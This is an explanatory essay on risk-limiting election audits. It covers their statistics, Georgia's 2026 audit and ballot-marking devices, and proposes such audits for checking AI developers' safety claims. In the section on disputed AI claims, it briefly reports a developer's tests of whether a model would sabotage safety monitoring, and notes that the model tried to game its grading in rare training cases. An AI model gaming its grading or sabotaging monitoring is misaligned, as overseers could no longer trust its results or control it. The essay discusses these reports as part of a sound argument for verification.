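# Risk-limiting election audits as a model for AI safety claims that skeptics can check

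## Election audits, AI safety claims and the people who doubt them

A risk-limiting audit checks who won an election. After machines count the votes and officials announce a winner, people draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and compare them with the announced result. They stop when the ballots give strong evidence that the announced winner really won. Until then they keep drawing, and the process can end in a hand count of every ballot. The method exists because the people who lost an election have reason to doubt the people who ran it.

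Companies that build AI systems also announce results that others have reason to doubt. A developer may state that a new model passed its safety tests, that it rarely fails in use, or that an accident happened in a certain way. Readers outside the company often have little evidence beyond its word. Whether risk-limiting audits could help them depends on how the method works, which a recent audit in the state of Georgia illustrates.

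### Georgia's audit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterm election, randomly selected Georgia state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice while Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, who was in charge of the election, looked on (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). The dice produced a random number that determined which bundles of ballots people would count by hand.

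*Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), by the local outlet Focal News, summarizes the official report. VotingWorks, a nonprofit commissioned by the secretary of state, finished the audits on November 18. They covered 20 contests with a risk limit of 5%, explained below. The counters checked 600 batches (bundles of ballots, each with its own machine subtotal) containing 1,050,204 ballots, or about 1,750 per batch. Because they checked some ballots for more than one contest, they made 1,539,171 comparisons, each of one ballot in one contest. The hand and machine readings agreed in 99.98% of these, leaving roughly 300 disagreements, which officials attributed to ordinary hand-counting error.

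Georgia's May primary was the first election in which the state audited as many as two contests, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The legislature then expanded the requirement in a special session. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* lists the races now covered as those for the U.S. Senate, the U.S. House and four state executive offices, plus one contest that a panel of state leaders picks from a list of lower offices. Georgia has 14 congressional districts, so the total is 20 contests. The law allowed a risk limit of up to 6% in 2026, and officials chose a stricter one.

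The audit supported the announced winner in every contest. Democrats had swept the statewide executive offices and taken the state House, so the losing side was mostly Republican. Raffensperger, who had himself run in the Republican primary for governor that year, certified the results a few days later (Tagami, 2026, *It's official*).

### What the audit tests

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of a risk-limiting audit. Officials set the risk limit, α, before the audit starts. A reported outcome is wrong if the reported winners differ from those that a perfectly accurate hand count of the paper ballots would show. If the outcome is wrong, the audit must correct it with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome is right, the audit must never change it. In Georgia, α was 0.05, so a wrong outcome had at least a 95% chance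 of being corrected.

A crude procedure already meets this definition, as Bernhard and colleagues point out. Officials roll a 20-sided die, accept the announced result without looking at any ballots if it shows a 1, and otherwise count every ballot by hand. A wrong result survives only when the die shows a 1, which happens 5% of the time. This is wasteful, because the state would pay for a full hand count 19 times out of 20 even when the machines had made no mistake. A well-designed audit gives the same guarantee but counts far fewer ballots when the announced result is right. Auditors start by assuming that the result is wrong, then use a statistical test to decide whether there is enough evidence to reject that assumption.

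A risk limit applies only to contests in which the announced winner is wrong. People often misread it as the chance that the announced winner is wrong, and MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* warns against this. Suppose the machines named the wrong winner in 10 of 1,000 contests. Audits with a 5% risk limit would fail to correct, on average, at most 0.5 of those 10 results. The audits pose no risk to the other 990 winners. So Georgia's 5% limit does not mean that each new officeholder has a one-in-20 chance of having lost.

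The audit also tests who won, not the exact vote totals. Suppose that two million people vote in a contest and the machines misread 0.02% of the ballots, which is 400. Those errors couldn't change the winner if the lead was 200,000 votes, but they could if it was 300. The 99.98% agreement in the headline about Georgia is therefore the wrong number to look at, since it is reassuring for a contest with a comfortable margin but could be worthless for a near tie. The important finding is that, in each contest, the errors in the sample were small enough relative to the margin to meet the 5% limit.

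Raffensperger claimed more than the audit could show when he said it had given voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure." The audit has a small, known chance of missing a miscount that puts the wrong candidate in office, and it relies on the paper ballots being accurate. If someone has added, removed or altered ballots, even a perfect hand count can confirm the wrong winner. Bernhard and colleagues therefore want officials to check that the paper is reliable before the audit begins.

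A recount, unlike a risk-limiting audit, verifies each candidate's vote total in one contest. State law often requires one when the margin is thin, which in Arizona means half a percent of the votes or less. Officials carry out audits routinely, whether or not a race was close. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, call audits "smart recounts" because ideally they give the same assurance about the winner with less work, across many contests at once and before the result becomes final.

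The more important contrast, which Hall and colleagues discuss at length, is with older election audits. Most states that checked paper ballots at all counted a fixed share of them (in California, 1% of precincts) and stopped. Statisticians at the time studied how large a sample had to be to find at least one error if the outcome was wrong. That is useful when any error would be alarming, but much less so for hand-marked ballots, because people and machines will always disagree about a few smudged or half-filled ovals. An audit of any size will find some discrepancies, and officials then need to know what to do about them.

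In November 2008, Boulder County, Colorado, ran an audit that had a good chance of catching an error if a local outcome was wrong, provided that no batch had more than a fifth of its votes miscounted. Hall and colleagues see no support for that assumption. The audit found errors in some contests but had no rule for what to do next, so it guaranteed no minimum chance of a full hand count, which is the only way to correct a wrong result. A risk-limiting audit must include a rule for escalation, which means enlarging the sample when the evidence for the reported outcome is not strong enough, if necessary until it includes every ballot.

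### From three counties to sixteen states

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first to develop methods of this kind. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (Stark, 2008) uses hand counts from a random sample of precincts to test the hypothesis that a full recount would find a different outcome. "Conservative" means that the true chance of wrongly confirming a result may be lower than the stated limit but never higher.

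Three California counties tried the idea in 2008, in four contests, with a risk limit of 25%. They chose a loose limit because they mainly wanted to learn what the work involved. In the first contest, a Marin County ballot measure in February with a margin of about 5%, staff had to hand count 4,336 of the 6,157 ballots, or about 70%. In a November contest in the same county, with a margin of 19%, they counted 3,347 of 121,295, or just under 3%. Hall and colleagues, who ran the pilots, concluded that the methods were still too complicated for routine large-scale use, partly because commercial election software made it hard to export the data.

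Colorado was the first state to adopt risk-limiting audits. Its legislature authorized pilots in 2009, Arapahoe County held one in 2013, and the whole state has used the method since 2017. As of August 2026, MIT Election Lab counted seven states that require risk-limiting audits, six that have run pilots and three that let officials choose them, for a total of 16. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* also gave 16 as the number of states that conduct them in June 2026. Thirty-six states still require older fixed-share audits.

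People sometimes disagree about whether an audit is risk-limiting. CTVotersCount's *New report faults post election audits in swing states* reports criticism that Georgia's audits, among others, are not true risk-limiting audits, and that computerized voting devices do not leave a trustworthy record of what voters wanted. Georgia prints its ballots on such devices. Its law also does not specify whether an audit can replace the official result. Verified Voting notes that the original figures stood after a full hand count of the 2020 presidential race. Under Bernhard and colleagues' definition, an audit that could not lead to a correction would not be risk-limiting.

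### Evidence for the people who lost

Bernhard and colleagues write that an election's outcome should be convincing to everyone, "and in particular to the losers", and should leave them no valid grounds for a challenge. They assume that any voter, official, manufacturer or piece of software might undermine an honest count. An observer who shares this assumption should still be able to confirm the result from the evidence. The word "valid" matters because a procedure can remove good reasons for rejecting a result but can't stop someone from rejecting it for no reason.

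That discussion opens with a phrase from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, "Trustworthiness before trust". Trust is an attitude toward a person or institution, and trustworthiness is a property of that person or institution. The public may distrust a careful official or trust a crooked one. If trust were the only aim, good publicity would work as well as a good audit and cost less. An audit is meant to make a result deserve belief and to let anyone inspect the grounds for believing it.

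In November, Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said that he stood by the accuracy of the results, that the audits were not really needed, and that he wanted the public to be sure. His assurance was no use to a Republican who doubted the count, since his office had run the election. The paper ballots and the dice used to randomize the audit were more useful, because they would have worked just as well if he had been lying. Surveys would be needed to find out whether losing voters change their minds after an audit.

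### The AI claims in dispute

AI developers make three sorts of claim that outsiders contest.

Evaluation claims describe how a model performed on tests, or what it can or will do. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. An outsider might wonder how many tests there were, whether Google published all of them, and who decided what counted as sabotage.

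Claims about failure rates concern how often something goes wrong. The same Google document includes one about training, where the model tried to game its grading in rare cases. Claims about everyday use are more consequential. For example, a developer might state that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 ends in dangerous medical advice. Like an election result, that claim describes a set of records too large for anyone to read in full, and a random sample of them would provide direct evidence about whether it is true.

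An incident claim is a claim that a harmful event involving an AI system happened in a certain way, or that such events are few or fully reported. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two foreign propaganda campaigns, and it judged that the Iranian campaign's AI-written comments had drawn little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The company held the account records, chose which cases to describe and assessed the damage.

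People on opposite sides have motives to reject an AI safety claim, even though it has no winners and losers as an election does. Some critics think developers understate danger because companies gain from calling their products safe. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on these grounds in October 2026. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

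Other critics think that developers exaggerate danger, either for publicity, since a frightening product sounds powerful, or to obtain rules that only large companies can meet. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training. The following month, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the usual term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

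This makes the election method harder to apply to AI claims. In a two-candidate race the losing side is obvious, and everyone on it suspects the same error, too many votes for the winner. An AI developer may announce one week that its model almost never misbehaves and the next that the model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers. The attorneys general would suspect the first statement and Sacks the second. An audit starts by assuming the claim is wrong, so its designers have to decide in advance which way it might be wrong, and a sample that satisfies one group of critics may be no use to the other.

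Such an audit would also leave some disputes unsettled. A sample of records could show whether a reported failure rate is accurate, but not whether Amodei wants regulation for the public's sake or for Anthropic's. Similarly, a hand count in Georgia could not show why Raffensperger ordered 20 audits. The election method avoids the problem of motive by making it irrelevant to the one question the audit answers.

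Applying risk-limiting audits to AI is a proposal, and it needs more than a willing developer. Hall and colleagues list what any hand check of an election requires before statistics are used: subtotals that officials publish before anyone picks the sample, the same ballots that the voters saw, and a way to count them that does not depend on the machines. For an AI claim, the counterparts might be a published test result, the stored logs behind it, and a reader who can judge those logs without relying on the developer's software. Third-party assessment does not supply these by itself. Even if the assessor is expert and honest, critics who cannot check the assessor's work have to trust the assessor instead of the developer.

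## How the statistical test puts the burden on the claimed result

Auditors start from the assumption that the reported winner did not win, which is called the null hypothesis in statistics. It is true if someone else got more votes or if the contest was a tie. The auditors don't have to believe it, but they confirm the result only if the paper ballots provide strong enough evidence against it.

Auditors start by assuming that the announced winner did not win. A small or careless sample leaves that null hypothesis standing, and the officials who announced the result have to get more evidence. That seems fair, since they hold the ballots and employ the staff. The opposite assumption would make the audit useless to a skeptic. If auditors assumed that the announced winner had won and looked for strong evidence to the contrary, a sample of ten ballots would hardly ever supply it, even if the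 machines had swapped the two candidates' totals, and auditors who read no ballots at all would confirm every result. Hall and colleagues put the auditor's question this way: if the outcome were wrong, would the audit probably have found more error than it did?

The same approach works for a developer's claim that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 ends in dangerous medical advice. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is one in 100,000 or higher. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations and finds no dangerous advice has very little evidence against that hypothesis. Even if one conversation in 100 ended in dangerous advice, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time.

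### Drawing ballots from a 55–45 contest

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) described what became the most widely tried form of risk-limiting audit. It is a ballot-polling audit, in which people draw individual ballots at random and read them. They need to know only the reported winner and margin, not how the voting system read each ballot.

Take a contest between two candidates with a reported result of 55% to 45%, and a risk limit of 5%. The auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. A ballot for the reported winner is more likely if the announced shares are right (55%) than if the contest was a tie (50%), so they multiply the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.10. For a ballot for the loser they multiply it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. They skip ballots with no valid vote for either candidate. When the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they reject the null hypothesis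 and stop. Ten draws might go like this:

| Draw | Ballot shows a vote for | Multiply by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 | Loser | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 4 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 5 | Loser | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 6 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 7 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 8 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 9 | Loser | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 10 | Winner | 1.10 | 1.42 |

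Seven of the ten ballots favored the reported winner, and the score has hardly moved. An audit could reach a score of 20 in as few as 32 ballots, but only if every one favored the reported winner. More typically, 100 ballots split 55 to 45 and multiply the score by about 1.65, so reaching 20 takes around six hundred ballots. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the average, which comes to 608 ballots here. By chance, some audits will be much shorter and others much longer. If the contest was really a tie, 100 ballots typically split evenly and cut the score to about 0.6.

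The number of ballots an audit needs to check hardly depends on the number of voters. California cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012) calculated that a polling audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win with roughly 97 ballots. Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 was 307 ballots per state.

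### Why auditors may check the score after every ballot

A losing candidate might suspect that officials will keep drawing ballots until they like the result. This would be a serious objection to a conventional statistical test, which is designed for one look at a sample of fixed size. If officials repeated such a test after every ballot and stopped at the first favorable result, they would have many chances to get that result by luck, and the true error rate would be well above the stated 5%.

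If the contest was really a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to favor either candidate, so the expected BRAVO score after one more draw is ½ × 1.10 + ½ × 0.90 = 1.00 times its present value. If the reported winner actually lost, fewer than half the ballots are for them, and the expected score falls. So under the null hypothesis that the reported winner did not win, the expected score starts at 1 and never rises, however many ballots the auditors draw.

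Suppose auditors run 1,000 audits of tied contests, stopping each one as soon as its score reaches 20 and otherwise continuing for as long as they like. The expected score in each is 1, so the scores should add up to about 1,000. Each audit that reaches 20 adds at least 20 to that total, and no score can be negative to offset it. So on average, at most 50 of the audits, or 5%, can reach 20. This limit holds no matter how often the auditors look at the score or why they stop. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

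*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) defines a test as anytime-valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that its score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. This bound holds even if officials keep drawing ballots in the hope of a better score.

*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) notes that auditors may also switch to a full hand count at any time, because nothing that makes a full count more likely can increase the risk of confirming a wrong winner. Switching early can cost the state money.

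### Checking the machine's reading of each ballot

Some voting systems store their reading of each paper ballot as a cast-vote record, but a polling audit doesn't use those records. In a ballot-comparison audit, people draw a ballot at random, read it, and check whether the machine read it the same way.

The arithmetic is easiest if the auditor orders a full hand count at the first mismatch. Suppose the reported margin is 10 percentage points. Switching one vote between the candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the reported winner can be wrong only if the machine misread at least 5% of the ballots. If the reported winner is wrong, the chance that a randomly drawn ballot matches its record is at most 95%, and the chance that 59 in a row match is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So about 60 ballots are enough if no discrepancy appears, compared with about 608 for the polling audit.

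Polling is less efficient because 45% of the ballots favor the loser even when the count is correct, and that noise makes the winner's lead harder to confirm. In a comparison audit of an accurate count, nearly every ballot matches. Comparison's advantage grows as the contest gets closer. The table gives the number of ballots each method needs for a two-candidate contest at a 5% risk limit, using the formula from Blom and colleagues for polling and the strict auditor's calculation for comparison.

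| Reported margin | Ballot polling (expected) | Ballot comparison (no mismatches) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 29 |
| 10 points | 608 | 59 |
| 5 points | 2,415 | 119 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 598 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots that must be examined in a comparison audit and quadruples the number in a polling audit. In a contest with a one-point margin, a polling audit is practical only if the electorate is large, and even then auditors must examine many ballots.

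No real jurisdiction would want the strict auditor, since a few mismatches are inevitable. Colorado's audit of the 2020 presidential race found hundreds. Lindeman and Stark give a more forgiving rule that an observer can check with pencil and paper. At a 10% risk limit, auditors who find no mismatches may stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's lead over the runner-up divided by all ballots cast. If the winner has 4,000 of 10,000 ballots and the runner-up has 3,500, m is 5% and the sample is 96 ballots. Each ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 28 ballots to the sample. A vote for the runner-up that the machine recorded for the winner adds 140, since a working machine should almost never make that mistake. Errors that hurt the winner shorten the audit, but by somewhat less.

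Merced, California, tried this in 2011 on a mayoral race with a margin of about 2.7%. The auditors compared 198 of 7,120 ballots, found that every reading matched, and stopped. Closer contests need larger samples. In *The Decisive Power of Indecision*, Fuller, Pai and Russell (2024) consider a one-point margin and a 5% risk limit. They calculate that, at the low error rates seen in practice, auditors need to sample 1,220 ballots for a 95% chance of finishing in one round, about twice as many as they would need with no errors.

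Georgia's million-ballot audit in November 2026 was so much larger because its counters checked whole batches against batch subtotals. Lindeman and Stark observe that auditors can learn almost as much from a random sample of 100 single ballots as from 100 entire precincts. Most of the ballots Georgia's staff handled therefore added little statistical evidence.

### One question for many kinds of contest

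Some elections have more than one winner or loser. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark (2020) showed that auditors can turn most elections into the same question of whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half. The method is called SHANGRLA, after the title's initials.

In a race between Alice and Bob, auditors assign each ballot a 1 if it shows a vote for Alice, a 0 for Bob, and 0.5 if it shows neither or both. Suppose Alice has 4,000 votes, Bob has 3,500, and 2,500 ballots are blank or invalid. The average is (4,000 + 1,250)/10,000, or 0.525. A tie would give 0.5. The null hypothesis is that the average is 0.5 or less, and auditors test it with a running score like BRAVO's.

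If there are more than two candidates, auditors run one test for each pairing of a reported winner with a reported loser. A race with eight candidates for three council seats needs 15 tests, all on the same sample. Auditors don't need the stricter threshold that statisticians normally use to guard against one of many tests succeeding by luck, because they confirm the result only if all 15 succeed. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one of the 15 null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting that one is no more than the risk limit.

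For a measure that needs a two-thirds majority, each ballot in favor counts as ¾, each ballot against as 0, and each invalid ballot as ½. If exactly two-thirds of the valid votes are in favor, the average is again one half. A claim that more than 99% of a model's logged answers were acceptable has the same form, so the mathematics would also apply to an AI developer's records, though agreeing on who decides what is acceptable would be harder.

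The test also works for comparison audits, where auditors assign each ballot a value according to whether the machine overstated or understated the winner's lead. With a reported margin of 10 points, a ballot that matches its record counts as about 0.526, and one that the machine wrongly gave to the winner counts as 0. If the count is accurate, the average value is just above one half, and enough overstatements bring it below one half.

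Choosing what to test can matter more than how to test it. In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the one in last place and pass those ballots to the voters' next choices. Blom and colleagues describe an election with about 22,000 ballots in which the two weakest candidates have 500 and 499 votes. Auditors using a polling audit would expect to draw 13 million ballots to confirm who came last, which has no bearing on who won. If they instead check that every other candidate beat those two combined, they expect to need about 49. RAIRE, an algorithm Blom and colleagues developed, searches for the set of statements that guarantees the winner and requires the least auditing. San Francisco tried SHANGRLA on an instant-runoff contest in November 2019.

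### Testing as betting

BRAVO sets the multipliers 1.10 and 0.90 by assuming the announced vote shares are correct. If the winner of the 55–45 contest really had 52%, a sample of 100 ballots will typically include 52 for the winner and 48 for the loser, which together shrink the score by about 10%. The audit will then probably end in a full hand count, even though the right person won by four points. Inaccurate shares still can't raise a wrong winner's chance of passing above the risk limit.

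Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, replaced the fixed guess with an estimate of the winner's share that auditors update before each draw. They base it on the ballots they have already read, usually blended with the announced result, and set the multipliers accordingly. They can use any estimate, and can change their method midway, as long as they don't use the ballot they are about to draw. When the announced shares were wrong but the winner was right, ALPHA needed fewer ballots than BRAVO, in some examples by five orders of magnitude. ALPHA needs a somewhat larger sample than BRAVO when the announced shares are exactly right, which they almost never are.

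In *RiLACS* (2021), Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas developed tests of the same family as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which serves as the test's score, and may not borrow. Before each draw, the gambler bets that the ballot will favor the reported winner, at odds that would be fair if the contest were a tie. BRAVO's multipliers amount to betting 10% of the gambler's wealth at even money every time, which makes the wealth grow fastest if 55% of the ballots favor the winner. Betting everything would double the wealth with each ballot for the winner, but the first ballot for the loser would reduce it to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

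This is perhaps the easiest version to explain to a defeated candidate. If the candidate were right, the gambler would be playing a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler. So if the gambler multiplies their money by 20, either the candidate is wrong or the gambler has had luck that comes at most once in 20 tries.

### Savings from 2025 and 2026

Auditors usually draw many ballots at once, then decide whether to draw another round. BRAVO was designed for decisions after every ballot. *MINERVA*, by Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, presents a more efficient polling test for audits conducted in rounds. That test has become a benchmark for newer methods.

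One of these concerns ballots that voters feed into a scanner themselves. To protect secrecy, such scanners drop the ballots into a bin in no particular order, so finding the one that matches a given cast-vote record can mean searching a whole batch. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reverses the search by having auditors pick a ballot at random, read the identifier that the scanner printed on it, and look up the matching record. Because a cheat could print one identifier on several ballots and leave false records whose identifiers appear on no ballot, the auditors also test for repeated identifiers. For a Connecticut-sized election with a one-point margin, the method needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling audits. Many places with such scanners now hand count whole batches instead, which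 would take over 500,000 readings at that margin, compared with about 1,200 for an ordinary ballot-comparison audit.

Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states at moderate margins, 95% to 99% of audit time goes into preparing the manifest, the list of what each box of ballots contains, rather than drawing and reading ballots. They propose checking the machines' own list statistically against rough measurements, such as the weight of the boxes. For a comparison audit in California with a three-point margin, they estimate from a model of staff time that this would cut the total time by a factor of about 438. The exact factor is less certain than the general point that sample size is a poor guide to how much work an audit takes.

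Freestone and colleagues reduce the number of ballots auditors must check by testing whether a party won a majority, rather than whether it won every seat it reportedly won. India's lower house has 543 seats, and a party needs 272 for a majority. If a party reportedly won 300, its majority is false only if at least 29 of those seats are wrong. The auditors keep a score for every seat the party reportedly won, multiply the 29 lowest scores, and stop when the product reaches 20, even if some close seats remain unsettled. In simulations, some based on India's 2014 election, this took up to almost a thousand times fewer ballots than confirming every seat the party had won.

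Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More With Less*, accept larger samples in return for simplicity. Auditors check only whether each record matches its ballot, and test whether the total number of mismatches is below the minimum that could change the outcome. This extends risk-limiting audits to some elections that had no efficient audit method, such as those that fill several seats from ranked ballots. But the test counts errors that hurt the winner the same as errors that helped them, so samples can become much larger. If the purpose is to convince people who lost, a test they can follow may be worth the extra counting.

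### The 1-in-20 complaint

Fuller and colleagues anticipated in 2024 that a losing candidate would call a 1-in-20 chance of error unacceptable. They list risk limits of 3% in Colorado, 5% in Georgia, 9% in Rhode Island and 10% in Virginia, so a losing candidate in Virginia could object to a 1-in-10 chance.

The 5% limit applies only to contests in which the reported winner really lost, and even there it is a worst case. In the 55–45 contest, the chance that a wrong result survives comes close to 5% only if the true result was a tie or very nearly one. If the machines swapped the candidates, so that the reported winner really got 45%, the cube of the score behaves as the score itself does in a tie. A winner's ballot multiplies the cube by 1.331 and a loser's by 0.729, so on average each ballot multiplies it by 0.45 × 1.331 + 0.55 × 0.729, which is just under 1. The audit confirms the swapped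 result only if the cube reaches 8,000, which is 20 cubed, and by the argument about the 1,000 audits the chance of that is at most 1 in 8,000. A cheat could choose a nearly tied contest instead, but would still face at least a 95% chance of a full hand count.

Candidates who want a stricter limit can have one with a moderately larger sample. At a limit of 0.1%, the score has to reach 1,000 instead of 20. Because the score grows by multiplication, the sample increases with the logarithm of the target, and ln 1,000 is about 2.3 times ln 20. The polling audit of the 55–45 contest would need about 1,390 ballots on average instead of 608, and the error-free comparison audit would need 135 instead of 59. A one-in-a-million limit would take only about 2,770 polled ballots.

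This makes limits of 5% or 10% hard to defend in contests with comfortable margins. They make more sense where an audit already has to count many ballots. A stricter limit would increase a polling audit of a one-point contest from about 60,000 ballots to about 140,000, and multiplying a Georgia-style count of whole batches by 2.3 could add more than a million ballots.

Fuller and colleagues also propose a method for a candidate who doesn't accept the audit at any risk limit. Each side's representatives examine the ballots under supervision and submit their own list of how every ballot reads. If two lists name different winners, they must disagree about at least one ballot, and inspecting that ballot gives evidence against one of them. After a few such checks, allowing for honest mistakes, only a truthful list should remain. The number of checks does not grow as the margin shrinks, so the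 method is most attractive in close contests, where ordinary audits are slowest. It requires someone to submit an accurate list, and the losing side to have the money and staff to read every ballot.

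## The record that the audit checks

The calculations so far are valid only if the paper ballots are genuine. Suppose someone changes the winner by replacing a box of 1,000 ballots in a storeroom with the same number of forgeries and altering the machines' records to match. Every ballot the auditors draw will agree with its record, the score will climb to 20 as usual, and the audit will confirm the wrong winner. A larger sample would not help, because the risk limit covers only mistakes in reading and adding up the ballots, not anything that happened to them earlier. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) write in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that sampling from an untrustworthy paper trail "cannot limit the risk" that a wrong result stands.

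### Software independence

Computers count almost all American votes, and testing cannot prove that a large program is free of errors or tampering. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that elections stop depending on such proof. They call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, imagines an adversary who can secretly replace every program in a voting system, and asks whether that person could rig an election without fear of detection. The adversary could do so if voters use a touchscreen that stores votes only in its own memory, because there is no other record to check the total against. If a scanner reads hand-marked ballots, the adversary can still make it report anything, but a hand count of the ballots will expose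 a false total. Officials can also use the ballots to determine who really won and correct the result without holding the election again. Rivest calls this strong software independence, and his maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) notes that federal voting-system guidelines adopted the principle of software independence in February 2021. The guidelines are voluntary. In August 2025 the government had certified only one system under them, and no one was using it yet, according to *Don't just trust, always verify* (Greenhalgh and Jefferson, 2025), a report by a computer scientist and an election-security adviser at the advocacy group Free Speech For People.

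Jamroga and colleagues also argue that software independence is necessary but not sufficient. Read literally, the original definition would accept a system that raised an alarm after every election, whether or not the outcome was correct. And being able to detect an error helps little unless the law permits the check, officials can afford it, and someone carries it out.

### Marks, seals and signatures

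A hand-marked ballot is good evidence mainly because the voter makes it. Voters sometimes fill in the wrong oval, but no software marks the ballot for them, so a hacker can't make thousands of them err in the same direction.

Officials then have to be able to show that the ballot reached the auditors unaltered. Jamroga and colleagues describe what a serious chain-of-custody check might involve. Before opening a box, staff compare its seal with a photograph taken at the polling place. If someone has disturbed the seal, staff interview everyone who has had the box since, examine every ballot in it for signs of forgery, and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed the pollbook.

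Even counting signatures, the simplest of these checks, can matter. In 2022 the voting system in Monmouth County, New Jersey, counted several precincts twice, and officials certified the losing candidate as the winner. Greenhalgh and Jefferson report that officials found the mistake only months later. Comparing the count with the pollbooks should have shown more votes than voters.

A compliance audit examines seals, signatures and procedures before any votes are sampled. If it fails, a hand count cannot fix the problem, and officials may need to hold a new election. Bernhard and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no state had adequate laws to ensure that the paper record survives intact or to produce evidence that it has.

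### Ballots that a machine prints

Most Georgia voters choose candidates on a touchscreen called a ballot-marking device, which prints a card with their choices in plain text and in a QR code. These machines printed nearly 5 million of the 5.25 million ballots cast in the state in November 2024. The scanners that produce the official count read only the QR code.

Georgia's auditors read the printed text on each ballot card, so their hand count can catch a QR code that doesn't match the text, but not a card whose text and code both show the same wrong vote. Only the voter could notice that error, in the few seconds between printing the card and scanning it.

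Appel and colleagues argue that voters can't be relied on to catch altered printouts. Suppose that malicious software switches 5% of the votes, enough to overturn a lead of almost ten points. If one voter in ten checks the printout carefully, and half of those remember whom they chose and notice the change, then 0.25% of voters, or one in 400, ask for a new ballot, and the other 4.75% of the votes stay switched.

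Even if officials hear about those complaints, a voter can't prove that the machine misprinted the card, since nobody else saw the screen and voters do sometimes press the wrong button. If officials voided the election whenever one voter in 400 complained, a small group of liars could cancel any election they expected to lose. Appel and colleagues therefore want voting systems to have two further properties. A system is contestable if it can always produce public evidence when an outcome is wrong, and defensible if it can produce convincing public evidence that a right outcome is right. They argue that ballot-marking devices have neither property.

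Officials could test the voting machines, but software can behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. Testers can disguise their test votes as real ones on election day, but Stark and Xie (2019) calculate in *They may look and look, yet not see* that such testing cannot reliably detect problems large enough to change an outcome.

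In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries, with 241 participants in total, and altered one contest on every printout. Among participants who got no reminder or other help, 40% looked at the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. When poll workers reminded people to check after voting, detection rose to 14% on average. When people also had a written list of candidates to vote for, and kept to it, 73% reported the error.

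These rates matter a great deal in a close race. At a polling place with 1,000 voters and a one-point margin, an attacker has to switch five votes without voters correcting them. If voters catch 20% of the misprints, the attacker has to alter slightly more than six ballots, and the polling place gets one or two complaints. If they catch 80%, the attacker has to alter 25, and the polling place gets 20 complaints, which might prompt an investigation.

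Studies of real elections have measured whether voters look at their printed ballots, not whether they notice errors. Researchers who watched a Tennessee polling place in 2018 found that half the voters didn't look at the printout, and the rest spent an average of four seconds on a ballot with at least 18 choices. In 2020 Georgia commissioned the largest study of this kind, covering more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained it through a public records request. Twenty percent of voters didn't check their ballots, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds, and 19% for longer.

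The study did not show that the system was accurate, though Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said it had done so "once and for all." The observers timed how long people looked at their ballots but planted no errors, so the study can't show how many voters would have caught one. Among people who got no reminder in the Michigan experiment, about six looked at their ballots for every one who reported the error.

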